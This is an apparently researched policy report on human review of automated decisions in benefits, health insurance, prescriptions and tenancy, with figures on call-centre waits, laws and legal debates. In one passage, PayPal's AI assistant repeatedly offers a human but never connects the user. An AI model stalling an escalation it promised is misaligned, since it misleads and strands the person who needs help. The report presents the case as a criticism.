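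NarxCare is software that searches state prescription registries and scores a patient's risk of misusing drugs. Kathryn had two sick dogs on opioids and sedatives, and the registries list a pet's prescriptions under the owner's name. She concluded that NarxCare had counted the dogs' drugs as hers, which is probably right, but nobody has confirmed it. Appriss, the company behind NarxCare, says pets' prescriptions very rarely raise a score. Kathryn also took a sedative herself, which increases the danger of opioids, so a careful doctor might have had questions even if her record had been correct.

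The doctors around Kathryn had the formal authority to override the score and prescribe, but they had good reason to be afraid of using it. Appriss says its scores should not decide anyone's treatment, yet most states require doctors to check the registry before prescribing these drugs, and a doctor who doesn't can lose their licence. Doctors also know that the authorities can prosecute them for prescribing to patients whom the software rates as high-risk.

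One pharmacist in the same article did override a score. Ryan Ward takes buprenorphine, a drug that treats opioid addiction and greatly reduces the risk of death. After six pharmacies had turned him away, a pharmacist at a seventh saw his very high overdose score, realised that refusing the drug would increase the risk of an overdose, and filled the prescription. But the score stayed in the system, and three years later other pharmacies were still refusing him.

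### Five things effective help requires

These cases failed at different points. To fix a problem like theirs, an organisation has to give its staff five things:

1. Access to the file and the reason. The person who answers needs the original documents, the data the system used and the factors that produced the result. SafeRent's customers got a score without the credit details behind it, according to the *Amended Complaint*. NarxCare's risk formulas are trade secrets, as the law article *Dosing Discrimination* notes, so even a doctor cannot check how the score came about. Patients may not know there is a score to question. One woman with chronic pain told KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* that nobody had mentioned hers when she was refused a painkiller.
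2. Competence. Somebody has to recognise a veterinary prescription, or know that a voucher pays the landlord directly. This takes knowledge of the subject as well as of the software's usual mistakes.
3. Authority to reverse the decision. The person must be able to change the result without a supervisor's approval in ordinary cases, and without fear of punishment for a reasonable decision that turns out badly.
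4. A way to enter the correction in every connected system. Ward's pharmacist could fill one prescription but could not stop the next pharmacy from seeing the same score. A complete repair would correct the source record, recalculate the score and notify everyone who had recently received the old one. Some states mark pets' prescriptions with a paw print on the doctor's screen, yet the drugs can apparently still raise the owner's score.
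5. A duty to report repeated errors. If three callers in a week have a stranger's wages on file, the matching rule is probably wrong, and other people have the same problem without knowing it. The report has to go to someone who can change the rule and must reply.

Jennifer Oliva, a law professor, told WIRED that Appriss leaves complaints to the states and that some states do not allow corrections. In those states, even a doctor with the first three powers could not get an error corrected.

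### Green's case against relying on human reviewers

Giving a reviewer these powers does not guarantee a better decision. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. It uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment when an algorithm produces a particular decision, so its criticism also covers the work of caseworkers and claims reviewers.

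Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made solely by machine, as the GDPR does. Green objects that an agency can escape such a rule by having an employee approve the output without thinking. Another fourteen documents rely on human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Those seven generally expect reviewers to understand the system, consider all the relevant information and be free to disagree.

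Green argues that people are bad at deciding when to disagree with an algorithm. London police officers using live facial recognition believed its matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk-assessment software, but they tend to detain people it would release, and they are often harsher towards Black defendants than towards others with the same score. But Green acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

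Green also objects that a promise of human review makes a bad system easier to adopt, and that when something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the employee who approved the output. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed human checks work, and get public approval before starting.

He also doubts the value of review on request, because it begins after the harm and depends on requests from people who may not know they can ask. Many of the people in the Missouri and Indiana cases were in this position. But a review can also be more accurate because someone asked for it. Suppose a system refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and a reviewer reverses 60 percent of the wrong refusals and 10 percent of the correct ones.

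| Who gets a review | Wrong refusals corrected | Correct refusals overturned |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 people | 60 | 90 |
| 120 people who ask, 80 of them wrongly refused | 48 | 4 |

Results improve in the second row because people with a good case are more likely to ask for a review, not because the reviewer is more skilled. If they also bring new evidence, such as a payslip, the reviewer should do better still. Much of Green's evidence comes from people predicting the future from the same facts as the software, which is harder than checking whose wages are on file. Even so, 52 of the 100 people wrongly refused get nothing in the second row, including 20 who never asked. Review on request therefore works best alongside checks that do not depend on a complaint.

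*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that good judgment by the official is not enough, because the person affected also needs room to understand, question and change the decision. Louis had the evidence to do this, but no one was willing to look at it.

### How often reviewers follow a wrong answer

Researchers often measure automation bias by counting the people who first judge a case correctly, then switch to the software's wrong answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, describes this method and notes that the effect of time pressure is still unclear. More time per case alone may therefore not solve the problem.

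The rate at which people follow bad advice from software varies a great deal. In *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), an experiment on identification tasks, it was 9.0 percent among the general public and 3.9 percent among cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Training might explain the difference, though cadets differ from the public in many other ways. The experiment measured only how often people followed bad advice, not how often they miss a problem because the software raises no alarm. That could happen when a caseworker sees a completed denial and nothing on the screen shows that the applicant called 15 times.

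The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. If an agency lets staff confirm a denial with one click but requires a written justification to reverse it, staff will probably reverse too few wrong denials.

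Other research is more encouraging. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Several of the nine used online workers who were paid to finish quickly and had no stake in the answers. Experts doing something close to their real jobs showed much weaker bias or none. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, found no sign that they rely too heavily on risk scores. The first field trial, with a sample of 1,891, detected no effect from the scores.

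The evidence on judges fits Green's, because judges can ignore scores often and still make worse decisions. The number of reversals alone is therefore a poor measure of quality for a benefits office or an insurer. The organisation also needs to know how many reversals were right, which it can find out by having an independent specialist redo a random sample of cases without seeing the software's answer.

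### Cigna and the 1.2 seconds

A lawsuit against the health insurer Cigna alleges that its doctors had the authority to decide claims but hardly used it. Cigna's PxDx system compares the procedure on a medical claim with the patient's diagnosis code and flags claims that do not match the company's coverage policy. A Cigna doctor then signs off on the denial. The plaintiffs allege that doctors approved denials in batches and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, a figure from a 2023 ProPublica investigation.

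Cigna denies this in the two sides' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), calling the figure inaccurate and saying it would not prove the plaintiffs' case anyway. According to Cigna, PxDx speeds up approval of necessary care, and its doctors can work efficiently because up-to-date coverage policies already contain the medical evidence. The company adds that denial letters explain the reason and how to appeal, and that its doctors would reverse a denial if they received information showing the service was necessary.

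Cigna's defence is partly plausible, because a doctor may not need long to confirm that a plan never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis. But the diagnosis code could be wrong or incomplete, and a doctor who sees only the code and the policy can't tell. No one would then consider the patient's actual condition unless the patient appealed.

In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd ruled that the plaintiffs could proceed with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to members and competed unfairly. He ruled this way partly because Cigna's own terms called for a human doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He dismissed the claim that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits. The plaintiffs could have revised that claim, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit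 Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025), but they chose not to.

A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) removed one plaintiff from the case in August, leaving two of the original six. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Under the schedule in the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the plaintiffs were to ask the court by October 29, 2026 to let them represent other members, and the two sides will argue over this until March 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for November 30, 2027. No court has yet decided how long the doctors spent on each claim or whether that was enough.

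### Laws that require a clinician to decide

California already required that a licensed clinician make any denial based on medical necessity, and the Cigna plaintiffs rely on that older rule. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies it explicitly to AI. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues can make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. Insurers must also ensure that any software they use in reviews uses information about the individual patient, not only data about groups.

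Other states have passed similar laws with different thresholds:

- Arizona's HB 2175, in effect since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, exercise independent judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.
- Texas's SB 815, passed in 2025, prohibits reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part. They can still use one for administrative support.
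- Maryland's HB 820, also from 2025, prohibits AI from denying, delaying or modifying care and from replacing the provider's role in the review.
- Nebraska's LB 77, in effect since January 2026, says only that AI cannot be the sole basis for a medical-necessity denial.

A doctor could satisfy Nebraska's wording with a quick signature, which is the same weakness Green found in rules about "solely" automated decisions. Arizona's wording most closely addresses the conduct alleged in the Cigna case, but it sets no minimum time, and a regulator would have to work out whether a doctor had used independent judgment. A minimum time would be easy to check, but a doctor could easily evade it by leaving each file open on the screen.

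These laws improve the original decision, but they do not give the patient someone to call. They also do not cover every refusal. A refusal caused by an expired authorization or a wrong insurance number may involve no judgment about medical necessity, so no clinician has to look at it. Marie Noon's wrongful Medicaid denial was about her eligibility, which these laws do not cover either. State insurance laws generally do not apply when an employer pays its workers' medical claims itself, because federal law governs those plans.

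### Proposals for benefits agencies

*Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) contains the most detailed proposals for public benefits. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, published it with the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, a project of TechTonic Justice and two other organisations. De Liban is the lawyer who sued Arkansas over its home-care algorithm.

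Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban say an agency should first ask whether it needs the algorithm at all. If it does use one, the staff who work with it should see what the applicant originally entered, how the system interpreted it, which factors counted, and the system's confidence level. They cite research in which wrong AI advice did less damage when people made their own judgment before seeing it. An agency could apply this by showing a reviewer the household's documents before the software's denial.

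Each employee should know the exact limits of their authority, for example whether they can replace a home-care assessment or only adjust it by a certain amount. Staff numbers should rise with the number of automated decisions, and managers should not reward employees for speed. This would use up some of the savings that led the agency to buy the software.

If an algorithm repeatedly makes the same error, such as giving people with cerebral palsy too few hours of care, someone with more authority than front-line staff should change the system so that staff don't have to keep correcting individual cases. The agency should also investigate if staff suddenly stop overruling the algorithm, since they may have become too busy or have learned that managers dislike reversals. Another proposal is that call-centre staff should tell callers about known errors that might affect them.

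The boldest proposal is that agencies should consider presuming a positive decision when they cannot provide timely oversight. This would reverse the default in Medicare drug plans, where missing the deadline for an urgent request in effect refuses it. Applicants would no longer be harmed by the agency's delay. However, some ineligible people would receive benefits, and in SNAP those payments would raise the error rate for which states may soon have to pay. A state would probably accept the rule only if the federal government excluded these payments from the rate.

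Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban admit that research does not yet show which kinds of oversight work best in benefits programmes or what training staff need. They reasonably ask agencies to test their methods as they go, but many of the proposals rest on experience with failed systems rather than trials of better ones.

### An agent who can pause the harm and a specialist who decides

Few people can assess a prescription, trace a rent payment and also interpret SNAP's income rules, and an organisation cannot put its specialists on every call. It can instead give the first person who answers the narrower power to stop the harm temporarily. A specialist then makes the decision.

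| Problem | What the first agent can do during the call | What the specialist decides |
|---|---|---|
| SNAP application about to expire without an interview | Stop the automatic denial and book the interview | Whether the household is eligible |
| SNAP cut based on someone else's wages | Record an appeal so that benefits continue | Whose wages they are and what the benefit should be |
| Refill refused over an expired authorization | Tell the pharmacy how to claim the emergency supply, if the plan has one | Whether to renew the authorization |
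| Opioids stopped because of a risk score | Connect the patient to a clinician on duty | Whether the record is right and the drug is safe |
| Rent posted to the wrong account | Suspend the late fee and the notice | Where the payment went |
| Rental application refused over a score | Hold the flat for a day | Whether the whole record supports the application |

The opioid case is an exception because continuing the drug could also be dangerous. An agent without medical training should not decide whether to continue it, so the patient has to reach a clinician at once. In the other cases, a mistaken pause usually does little harm. If a state pays an extra week of SNAP to an ineligible person on the average benefit, it loses about $44.

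Pausing also changes how quickly each person has to respond. If the pause lasts for a time P, the earlier condition for help to arrive before the harm becomes two conditions:

A < H

R + D + S < H + P

The person must reach the first agent, and the agent must put the pause into effect, before the harm occurs. The pause must then leave enough time to reach the specialist, get a decision and restore what the person lost. For example, a tenant with three working days left on a notice must reach the first agent within those three days. If the agent suspends the notice for five working days, the specialist has eight working days to finish.

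When the first agents pass cases to a queue, specialists are easier to staff because none have to be kept free for sudden surges. The first agents need less training, so more of them can share the same calls. In SNAP, a contractor's employee could record the appeal or book the interview and leave the eligibility decision to the civil servants who must make it.

The arrangement can also become another layer for callers to get through, as the insurer's departments did for the patient who needed seizure drugs. To avoid this, the first agent should pass on the file with a note of what the caller said, and remain responsible for the case until a named specialist accepts it. The pause should last until that specialist decides, because a fixed end date would let the original refusal take effect while the file was still in the queue.

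## Measuring and enforcing access to a person

An average wait time usually includes only the callers who got through, so an office can improve its average by disconnecting more people. A response-time limit is hard to enforce unless the office must also count failed calls.

### How a bad phone line can report a good average

Suppose a benefits office gets 1,000 calls in a day from people who want to speak to someone. When the queue is full, its phone system plays a recording and disconnects the caller, as Missouri's did. This happens to 600 calls. The other 400 join the queue, where 100 callers hang up and 300 reach a person. Of those 300, 270 wait an average of 6 minutes and 30 wait an average of 26 minutes.

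Average wait = (270 × 6 + 30 × 26) / 300 = 8 minutes

The office can truthfully report an eight-minute wait, even though 70 percent of the calls never reached anyone. Suppose also that the 1,000 calls came from 500 people, and that the office spoke to 260 of them and fixed the problem for 180 within a week.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average wait of answered calls | 8 minutes |
| Average wait among the slowest tenth of answered calls | 26 minutes |
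| Calls blocked before joining the queue | 60% |
| Abandonment rate among calls that joined the queue | 25% |
| Calls that reached a person | 30% |
| Calls per person | 2 |
| People whose problem the office fixed within a week | 36% |

If the office let fewer callers wait in its queue, it would block more calls, and both the average wait and the abandonment rate would probably fall. The abandonment rate also depends on whether it is calculated from queued calls or all calls. A hundred hang-ups are 25 percent of 400 queued calls but 10 percent of 1,000 total calls.

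The share of all requests for a person that lead to a conversation within the time limit is harder to manipulate. If the wait was under 15 minutes for all 270 quicker calls and longer for all 30 slower ones, that share is 27 percent. It cannot rise because callers are disconnected or give up. For callbacks, the measured wait should include all the time until the conversation starts.

An office could still do well on this measure by answering quickly without solving callers' problems, so it also needs to track how long each problem takes to fix. That time should start with the person's first attempt to call, even if the call failed, and end when they have the food, medicine or tenancy again. This requires linking phone records to case files. Missouri's software already looked up each caller's case, so an agency with a similar system would have much of the data.

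### Accurate figures that mislead

The Social Security Administration's national line had an official average wait of 15 minutes in fiscal year 2025. SSA OIG recalculated the agency's published figures and found them accurate, although the average leaves out the time people wait for a callback. About 33 million calls reached an employee that year, 23.8 million of them through callbacks that took an average of 108.6 minutes. Counting that time brings the average wait to roughly an hour and a half:

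15 + 108.6 × (23.8 / 33.1) ≈ 93 minutes

About 25 million more calls ended without any service, and neither figure includes their waits. The agency had no data on the median wait, which would have shown how long a typical caller waited. It also did not record the estimated waits it gave people who accepted callbacks, so nobody could check whether it kept to them.

The agency changed which measures it published as its leadership changed. In March 2025 it added 13 measures to its website, including average hold and callback times. By July it had removed most of its phone measures, including callback waits, but kept the official average. A legal duty to publish a fixed set of figures would prevent such changes.

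Staff at the IRS, the US tax agency, answered only 21 percent of the 48.1 million calls it received in the 2026 filing season, according to its internal watchdog, the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2026). The average hold time was 14 minutes. The agency's traditional "Level of Service" measure leaves out calls to some phone lines, calls sent to automated answers, and callers who hang up before joining a queue. Some callers who did not reach staff may have got what they needed from a recording, but the measure cannot show how many.

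### What states must report about Medicaid

States have sent monthly Medicaid call-centre data to CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, since 2013. CMS has published the figures since July 2023. It released the July 2026 data on October 30, according to its *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility Operations and Enrollment Snapshot*, which also covers CHIP, the public insurance programme for children. The agency plans to collect the monthly reports "indefinitely".

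CMS's *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility and Enrollment Performance Indicators Data Dictionary* (2014) includes three call-centre measures: the number of calls, the average wait and the average abandonment rate. It does not include the longest tenth of waits, blocked calls or repeat calls.

Some of the counting rules in CMS's *Medicaid and CHIP Performance Indicators* (2025) are better than Social Security's. CMS tells states to include in their wait times both the time spent in the automated menu and the time spent in any later queue after a transfer. Counting the later queue matters because the first person to answer often can't handle a complex case. Yiu and Edwards's *Unwinding Call Center Data Shows Ongoing Problems* (2023) warned that the real wait for help was therefore often far longer than the reported one. But CMS's rules do not explain how to count callbacks or callers who get a busy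 signal, so a state could probably leave out many of its worst failures.

The published figures suggest that states do not all count in the same way. These come from CMS's *May 2026* (2026), a monthly report on Medicaid operations:

| State | Average wait | Abandonment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 68 minutes | 1% |
| Idaho | 53 minutes | 2% |
| California | 32 minutes | 19% |
| Missouri | 13 minutes | 17% |
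| Minnesota | 8 minutes | 29% |
| North Carolina | 0 minutes | 1% |

It is hard to believe that almost all callers in Georgia hold for over an hour when more than a quarter of those in Minnesota give up within minutes. Georgia may be counting callbacks as waits. North Carolina's wait of zero means an average of less than 30 seconds, which is surprisingly short if it includes time spent in the phone menu. CMS warns that the data are difficult to compare because states run their call centres differently. The figures are more useful for following one state over time, provided it does not change its method.

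CMS has used the data to put pressure on states. In August 2023 it warned 16 of them about long waits, according to Becker's *16 states with excessive Medicaid call center wait times, per CMS*. One of them, Missouri, had a 48-minute average wait and a 44 percent abandonment rate. Both figures were much lower by May 2026. However, the state had told KCUR (2023) that CMS's data included calls about other programmes and that updated reporting would show shorter waits, so some of the improvement may come from counting different calls.

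### The gap in SNAP reporting

SNAP seems to have no equivalent. In *Missourians seeking food assistance saw call center wait times increase*, a US Department of Agriculture spokesperson told News From The States that no federal regulations dealt specifically with call-centre waits. The department said it would monitor Missouri's progress and work with the state on solutions. In *What We Measure Matters*, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities called on Congress and federal agencies to make all states report the same measures of access to SNAP and Medicaid.

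Some SNAP calls appear in the Medicaid data because CMS tells states to include phone lines that serve both programmes. The published average wait combines calls about both, so it cannot show whether SNAP callers wait longer than Medicaid callers.

A few states go further than federal law requires. Since January 2026, *Welfare and Institutions Code section 14000.8* has required California counties to report their Medicaid call volumes, abandonment rates and average waits by language every month. The state publishes the results quarterly, and the state health department (DHCS) dashboard, *County Medi-Cal Call Center Data*, also counts calls made outside working hours. The breakdown by language is valuable because an overall average can hide long waits for smaller groups. If 900 English speakers wait 5 minutes and 100 Vietnamese speakers wait an hour, the overall average is only 10.5 minutes.

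Massachusetts publishes SNAP phone wait times by time of day, which can show applicants when to call. But the wait chart in the state's *Performance Scorecard* (2026) for June covers only the 43,947 callers who spoke to staff.

### Penalties under AB 1609

California's AB 1609 does not require companies to record or report how long customers wait. The Reason Foundation criticised this omission in March 2026, pointing out that the attorney general would have to prove violations from customers' complaints alone. The criticism applies more strongly to the final law, because legislators later removed a requirement that companies have a process for complaints about not reaching a person. Prosecutors can demand any records a company has, but a company does not break this law by keeping none.

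The final law made enforcement easier by penalising even a single violation, while the March version penalised only a "pattern or practice" of violations. A company faces a penalty of up to $5,000 for the first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one.

The law does not define how to count violations. If a company unlawfully keeps 1,000 customers waiting and a court counts each customer as a violation, the maximum penalty is just under $10 million. If the court treats the understaffed phone line as one violation, the maximum is $5,000. That is about a twentieth of what it costs to keep one more agent on the phones for a year, so a company might find it cheaper to pay the penalty than to add staff.

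The customer gets nothing directly from either result. AB 1609 creates no private right to sue, although it leaves duties and remedies under other laws in place. California's unfair competition law lets people who have lost money sue over unlawful business practices, sometimes even when the law that was broken doesn't itself let them sue. No court has decided whether this applies to violations of AB 1609, and many people who waited too long to reach a person could not show a financial loss.

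### Who can act, and what the affected person gets

| Tool | Who can use it | What the affected person gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1609's civil penalties | Public prosecutors | Possibly better service later | No duty to keep records of waits |
| Private lawsuit | The affected person, if the law allows it | A court order or compensation, if they win | Slow, and usually needs a lawyer |
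| Federal supervision of states | The agency that funds the programme | Possibly better service later | Withholding money can hurt the service |
| Ombudsman | Anyone with a complaint | Help with their own case | Usually can recommend but not order |
| Automatic approval or continued supply | Nobody has to act, once a valid request is in | The medicine or benefit itself | Some ineligible people benefit too |

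Lawsuits can uncover evidence that an agency would not publish, as *Holmes v. Knodell* did. But they are too slow for someone who needs food this week, unless a court grants an emergency order.

Federal agencies can act for a whole state at once. When USDA warned governors about late SNAP decisions in 2025, it also announced a five-step process for increasing pressure on slow states. That process concerns how long applications take, so a state that answers few calls but decides applications on time might never enter it. The strongest sanction, withholding federal money for running a state's offices, is awkward to use because the state may then have to cut the staff who answer the phones.

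An ombudsman is better placed to help one person, because that person can complain without proving that anyone broke the law. But Monique Moody was still waiting for a decision on her food benefits after going to the ombudsman in Arizona. The office would be more useful if it could pause a denial while it investigated the complaint.

### Automatic approval in health insurance

California's *Insurance Code section 10123.191*, for example, gives an insurer 72 hours to answer a prior authorization request for a prescription drug, or 24 hours if the request is urgent. If the insurer misses the deadline, the request counts as approved for the duration of the prescription, including refills. The same applies to a request to skip "step therapy", in which a patient must try a cheaper drug first.

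This is the opposite of Medicare's rule on missed deadlines for urgent drug requests. Suppose the woman with two days of insulin left has a private policy covered by the California rule, and her doctor sends a complete request at 4 p.m. on Friday. If the insurer does nothing, she has approval by 4 p.m. on Saturday. If collecting the drug takes up to 16 hours, she has it by 8 a.m. on Sunday, eight hours before she runs out. She has to reach her doctor but not the insurer.

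The approval also has to appear in the insurer's software. Otherwise the pharmacy's claim will fail again, and the patient will need a person to explain that her drug is already approved by law. An insurer could avoid this by having its system record the approval when the deadline passes.

Tennessee has a slower version for non-urgent requests. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, a request can count as approved if, within seven calendar days, the insurer neither decides it nor asks for all the information it needs. If the insurer asks for more, it gets another five days once the information arrives. California's time limit also starts only when the request is complete. An insurer could therefore delay approval by asking for one more document, so regulators should check how often this happens and whether the document was necessary.

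An insurer can also avoid automatic approval by refusing requests just before the deadline. To detect this, a regulator could compare refusals made in the last few hours with earlier ones. If patients win far more appeals against the late refusals, the insurer is probably using them to get more time.

The cost of automatic approval depends mostly on how often the insurer is late. Suppose it misses the deadline on 20 of 1,000 requests and would have refused four of those. If each drug costs $2,000 a month and the prescription lasts a year, the four approvals cost $96,000, about as much as keeping one customer service agent on the phones for a year. An insurer that often misses deadlines would have good reason to hire more reviewers.

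Approving a prescription automatically when the insurer's decision is late could be dangerous for some drugs. NAIC, the association of US insurance regulators, notes that prior authorization exists partly to catch harmful drug interactions. Automatic approval therefore suits an insulin renewal better than a first opioid prescription. For riskier drugs, a clinician could authorize a few days' supply while the insurer decides.

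Little evidence exists on how these rules work in practice. *State Restrictions on Prior Authorization* notes that insurers do not readily release their data, which makes the effects of any reform hard to predict. Regulators could learn a good deal by requiring insurers to report how many requests they approved by default, how many of the patients in those cases got the drug, and how refusal rates changed.

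### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for federal legislation to override state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy, except laws on states' own use of AI.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. A court would have to strike the law down, or Congress or an agency using powers granted by Congress would have to override it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In early December 2026, AB 1609 and Colorado's law on automated decisions were both still due to apply from January 1, 2027, although a federal court had paused enforcement in Colorado.

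The risk to each rule depends largely on whether it is about AI. Colorado's right to human review applies only when software influenced the decision, so it is an obvious target. AB 1609's duty to disclose chatbots is also exposed. Its 15-minute limit is safer because it applies to large companies whether or not they use AI, but a broadly worded federal law might still cover it when a customer asks a chatbot for a person. California's automatic approval rule does not mention AI and sets a deadline for the insurer however the insurer makes its decisions.

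Overriding state laws would not affect the federal rules on SNAP hearings and emergency Medicaid drug supplies. The proposed exception for states' own use of AI would still let a state require its benefits agency to provide a person.

Older federal laws already limit how states can regulate drug coverage. If the woman who needs insulin is covered by a Medicare drug plan, or by an employer that pays its workers' claims itself, California's automatic approval rule will not help her, whatever happens to state AI laws.

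## Arguments for and against a legal mandate

Supporters of a reachability requirement focus on the individual caller, who depends on the organisation and is harmed by its mistakes. Opponents mostly consider the whole caseload, and argue that providing a human is an expensive and unreliable remedy and that better software would help more people for the same money. Most of the scholarly debate is about human review, while the customer service laws are about human contact, so an argument against one doesn't always apply to the other.

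### Callers who cannot leave

A company that treats its callers badly usually loses them if they can go elsewhere. The writer Cory Doctorow (2026) argues in *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots* that bad service saves money only for companies with "hostages, not customers". SNAP households fit this description best, because each has only one state agency to apply to. A tenant whose payment went to the wrong account would have to move to get a different rent portal.

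State agencies don't seek profit, and voters can in theory punish a government that neglects its phone lines. This pressure was weak in Missouri, where callers to the interview line still waited an average of about 50 minutes three years into a federal lawsuit.

In a letter that Doctorow quotes, business groups asked for a veto of AB 1609 and said the law should "preserve human escalation when needed" and otherwise leave companies free to choose their tools. Doctorow replies that a company with a good chatbot has nothing to fear, since its customers will choose the chatbot. This is mostly right, because AB 1609 does not ban chatbots and a company needs fewer agents if fewer customers ask for one. But the company cannot predict how many will ask on a bad day, so it still has to pay some agents to be available.

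### Who pays when the software is wrong

The California Senate Judiciary Committee points out that a company saves money by replacing an agent with a chatbot, while its customers lose time. In public benefits, they can lose much more than time. A government interviewer costs about $44 an hour, so a 12-minute call costs about $8.80. Suppose an agency gives the call to software instead, and a share p of callers lose $440 in benefits that a person would have saved for them. The callers lose more than the agency saves if

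p × 440 > 8.80

p > 2%

If p is 5 percent, the agency saves $8.80 a call and callers lose an average of $22, but only the saving appears in the agency's budget.

This is a good reason to regulate, but not necessarily to require a human. The law could instead make the agency compensate everyone it wrongly refuses, and let it find the cheapest way to avoid mistakes. But people who give up after a refusal rarely claim compensation, so the agency would not pay for many of its worst failures.

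### Cases the software did not expect

Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into the result (Huq, 2020). In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, opposes a general right to a human decision but treats her case as the best reason for one.

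Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions rely too much on facts that are easy to quantify, which changes the nature of the decision. The Indiana woman missed her renewal interview because she was in hospital, and that explanation fits poorly into a field for income or household size. But she lost her benefits even though a person answered her call. Solove and Matsumi also concede that people often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output.

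The argument from unusual cases is stronger against older eligibility software than against current AI agents, which can understand a caller who explains that she was in hospital. The organisation still has to decide whether the agent may act on her explanation.

Some consumer advocates want the right to reach a human to cover every kind of problem. Elliott (2026), in *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*, describes Amy Pollick, who contacted PayPal after hackers emptied her account. The company's AI assistant offered to connect her to a person but never did, though she typed "Yes" four times. Elliott objects that the laws on human review cover only decisions they label "significant" or "consequential", which do not include a hacked account. Pollick lost $125, which could leave someone unable to pay the rent.

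The US government considered a universal right to reach a person in August 2024, when the White House announced plans for a rule that would let customers do so by pressing a single button. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was supposed to write the rule but, according to Elliott, never proposed one. A drawback of a universal right is that people with critical needs would share the queue with everyone else unless the organisation gave them priority.

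### The value of being heard

In the United States, most proposals for regulating AI concentrate on checking systems before and during use. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to challenge decisions as well, modelled on due process. They sort such rights along two lines: whether the law sets a fixed rule or a flexible standard, and whether it provides only a procedure or also a substantive right. Provisions that already exist or that the White House has proposed can illustrate all four combinations:

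| | Fixed rule | Flexible standard |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly a procedure | SNAP: a meeting within two working days for applicants refused seven-day service | Colorado: human review "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Also a substantive right | SNAP: benefits continue at the old level after a timely appeal | White House Blueprint: "timely human consideration and remedy" |

For critical needs, a fixed rule that grants a substantive right is usually the most useful, because a household then knows in advance that it will have food while it disputes a decision.

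People may also value a hearing even when it doesn't change the decision. According to this argument, which Huq describes but rejects, people feel a need to explain themselves, and losing the chance can damage their self-worth. Some research finds that people are more willing to obey officials who have listened to them, although other researchers dispute this.

Huq replies that a human decision can be humiliating too. A hurried official may judge an applicant in a few minutes or dislike them, and people who claim welfare already face stigma. An impersonal machine could spare them that humiliation. Huq suspects that the demand for a human is "little more than an aesthetic preference" that future generations may not share.

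Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue for human judges for a different reason, which is that whoever passes judgment should also be liable to be judged. A juror could one day be a defendant, and so has reason to treat the defendant as an equal under rules that bind them both. A machine cannot stand trial, so Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would accept robot judges only once there are robot defendants.

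*Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) argues that some judgments should stay human even if machines become demonstrably better in every practical sense. According to the paper, people who could change places with those they judge are more likely to show mercy, and mercy cannot be automated.

The main example used to support the role-reversal argument is the criminal jury, and the argument is harder to apply to food benefits. SNAP's income limits leave little room for mercy. Officials have more room when they decide whether someone had good cause for missing a deadline, since an official who has been ill or looked after a sick child may recognise a good excuse. Huq answers that mercy is discretionary, so nobody can have a right to it. A machine might also achieve the purposes of role reversal, such as restraint and equal treatment, in some other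 way.

If Brennan-Marquez and Henderson are right, their argument supports review by a human with discretion, but it gives little reason for a 15-minute limit on reaching a call-centre worker. Doctorow describes such workers as following scripted flowcharts that rarely end in help, and someone in that position cannot show mercy any more than an automated system can.

### Huq's case for a better machine

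*A Right to a Human Decision* is the most thorough argument against human review as a right. Huq looks at errors across all decisions rather than in one person's case. He argues that machines often make fewer mistakes than people at tasks both can do, and that a human reviewer will miss some of the machine's mistakes and add new ones.

The main evidence comes from criminal justice. In 2005 the US Supreme Court let federal judges depart from sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found larger racial disparities. When probation officers overrode risk assessments, the predictions became less accurate overall.

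Huq argues that limiting review to people who were refused would not solve the problem. Some of those who ask for review will have been wrongly refused, like Catherine Taylor. Others, whom Huq calls "Elizabeth Taylors", will persuade the reviewer to reverse a correct refusal. In a welfare programme, their benefits may come at the expense of someone who needs them.

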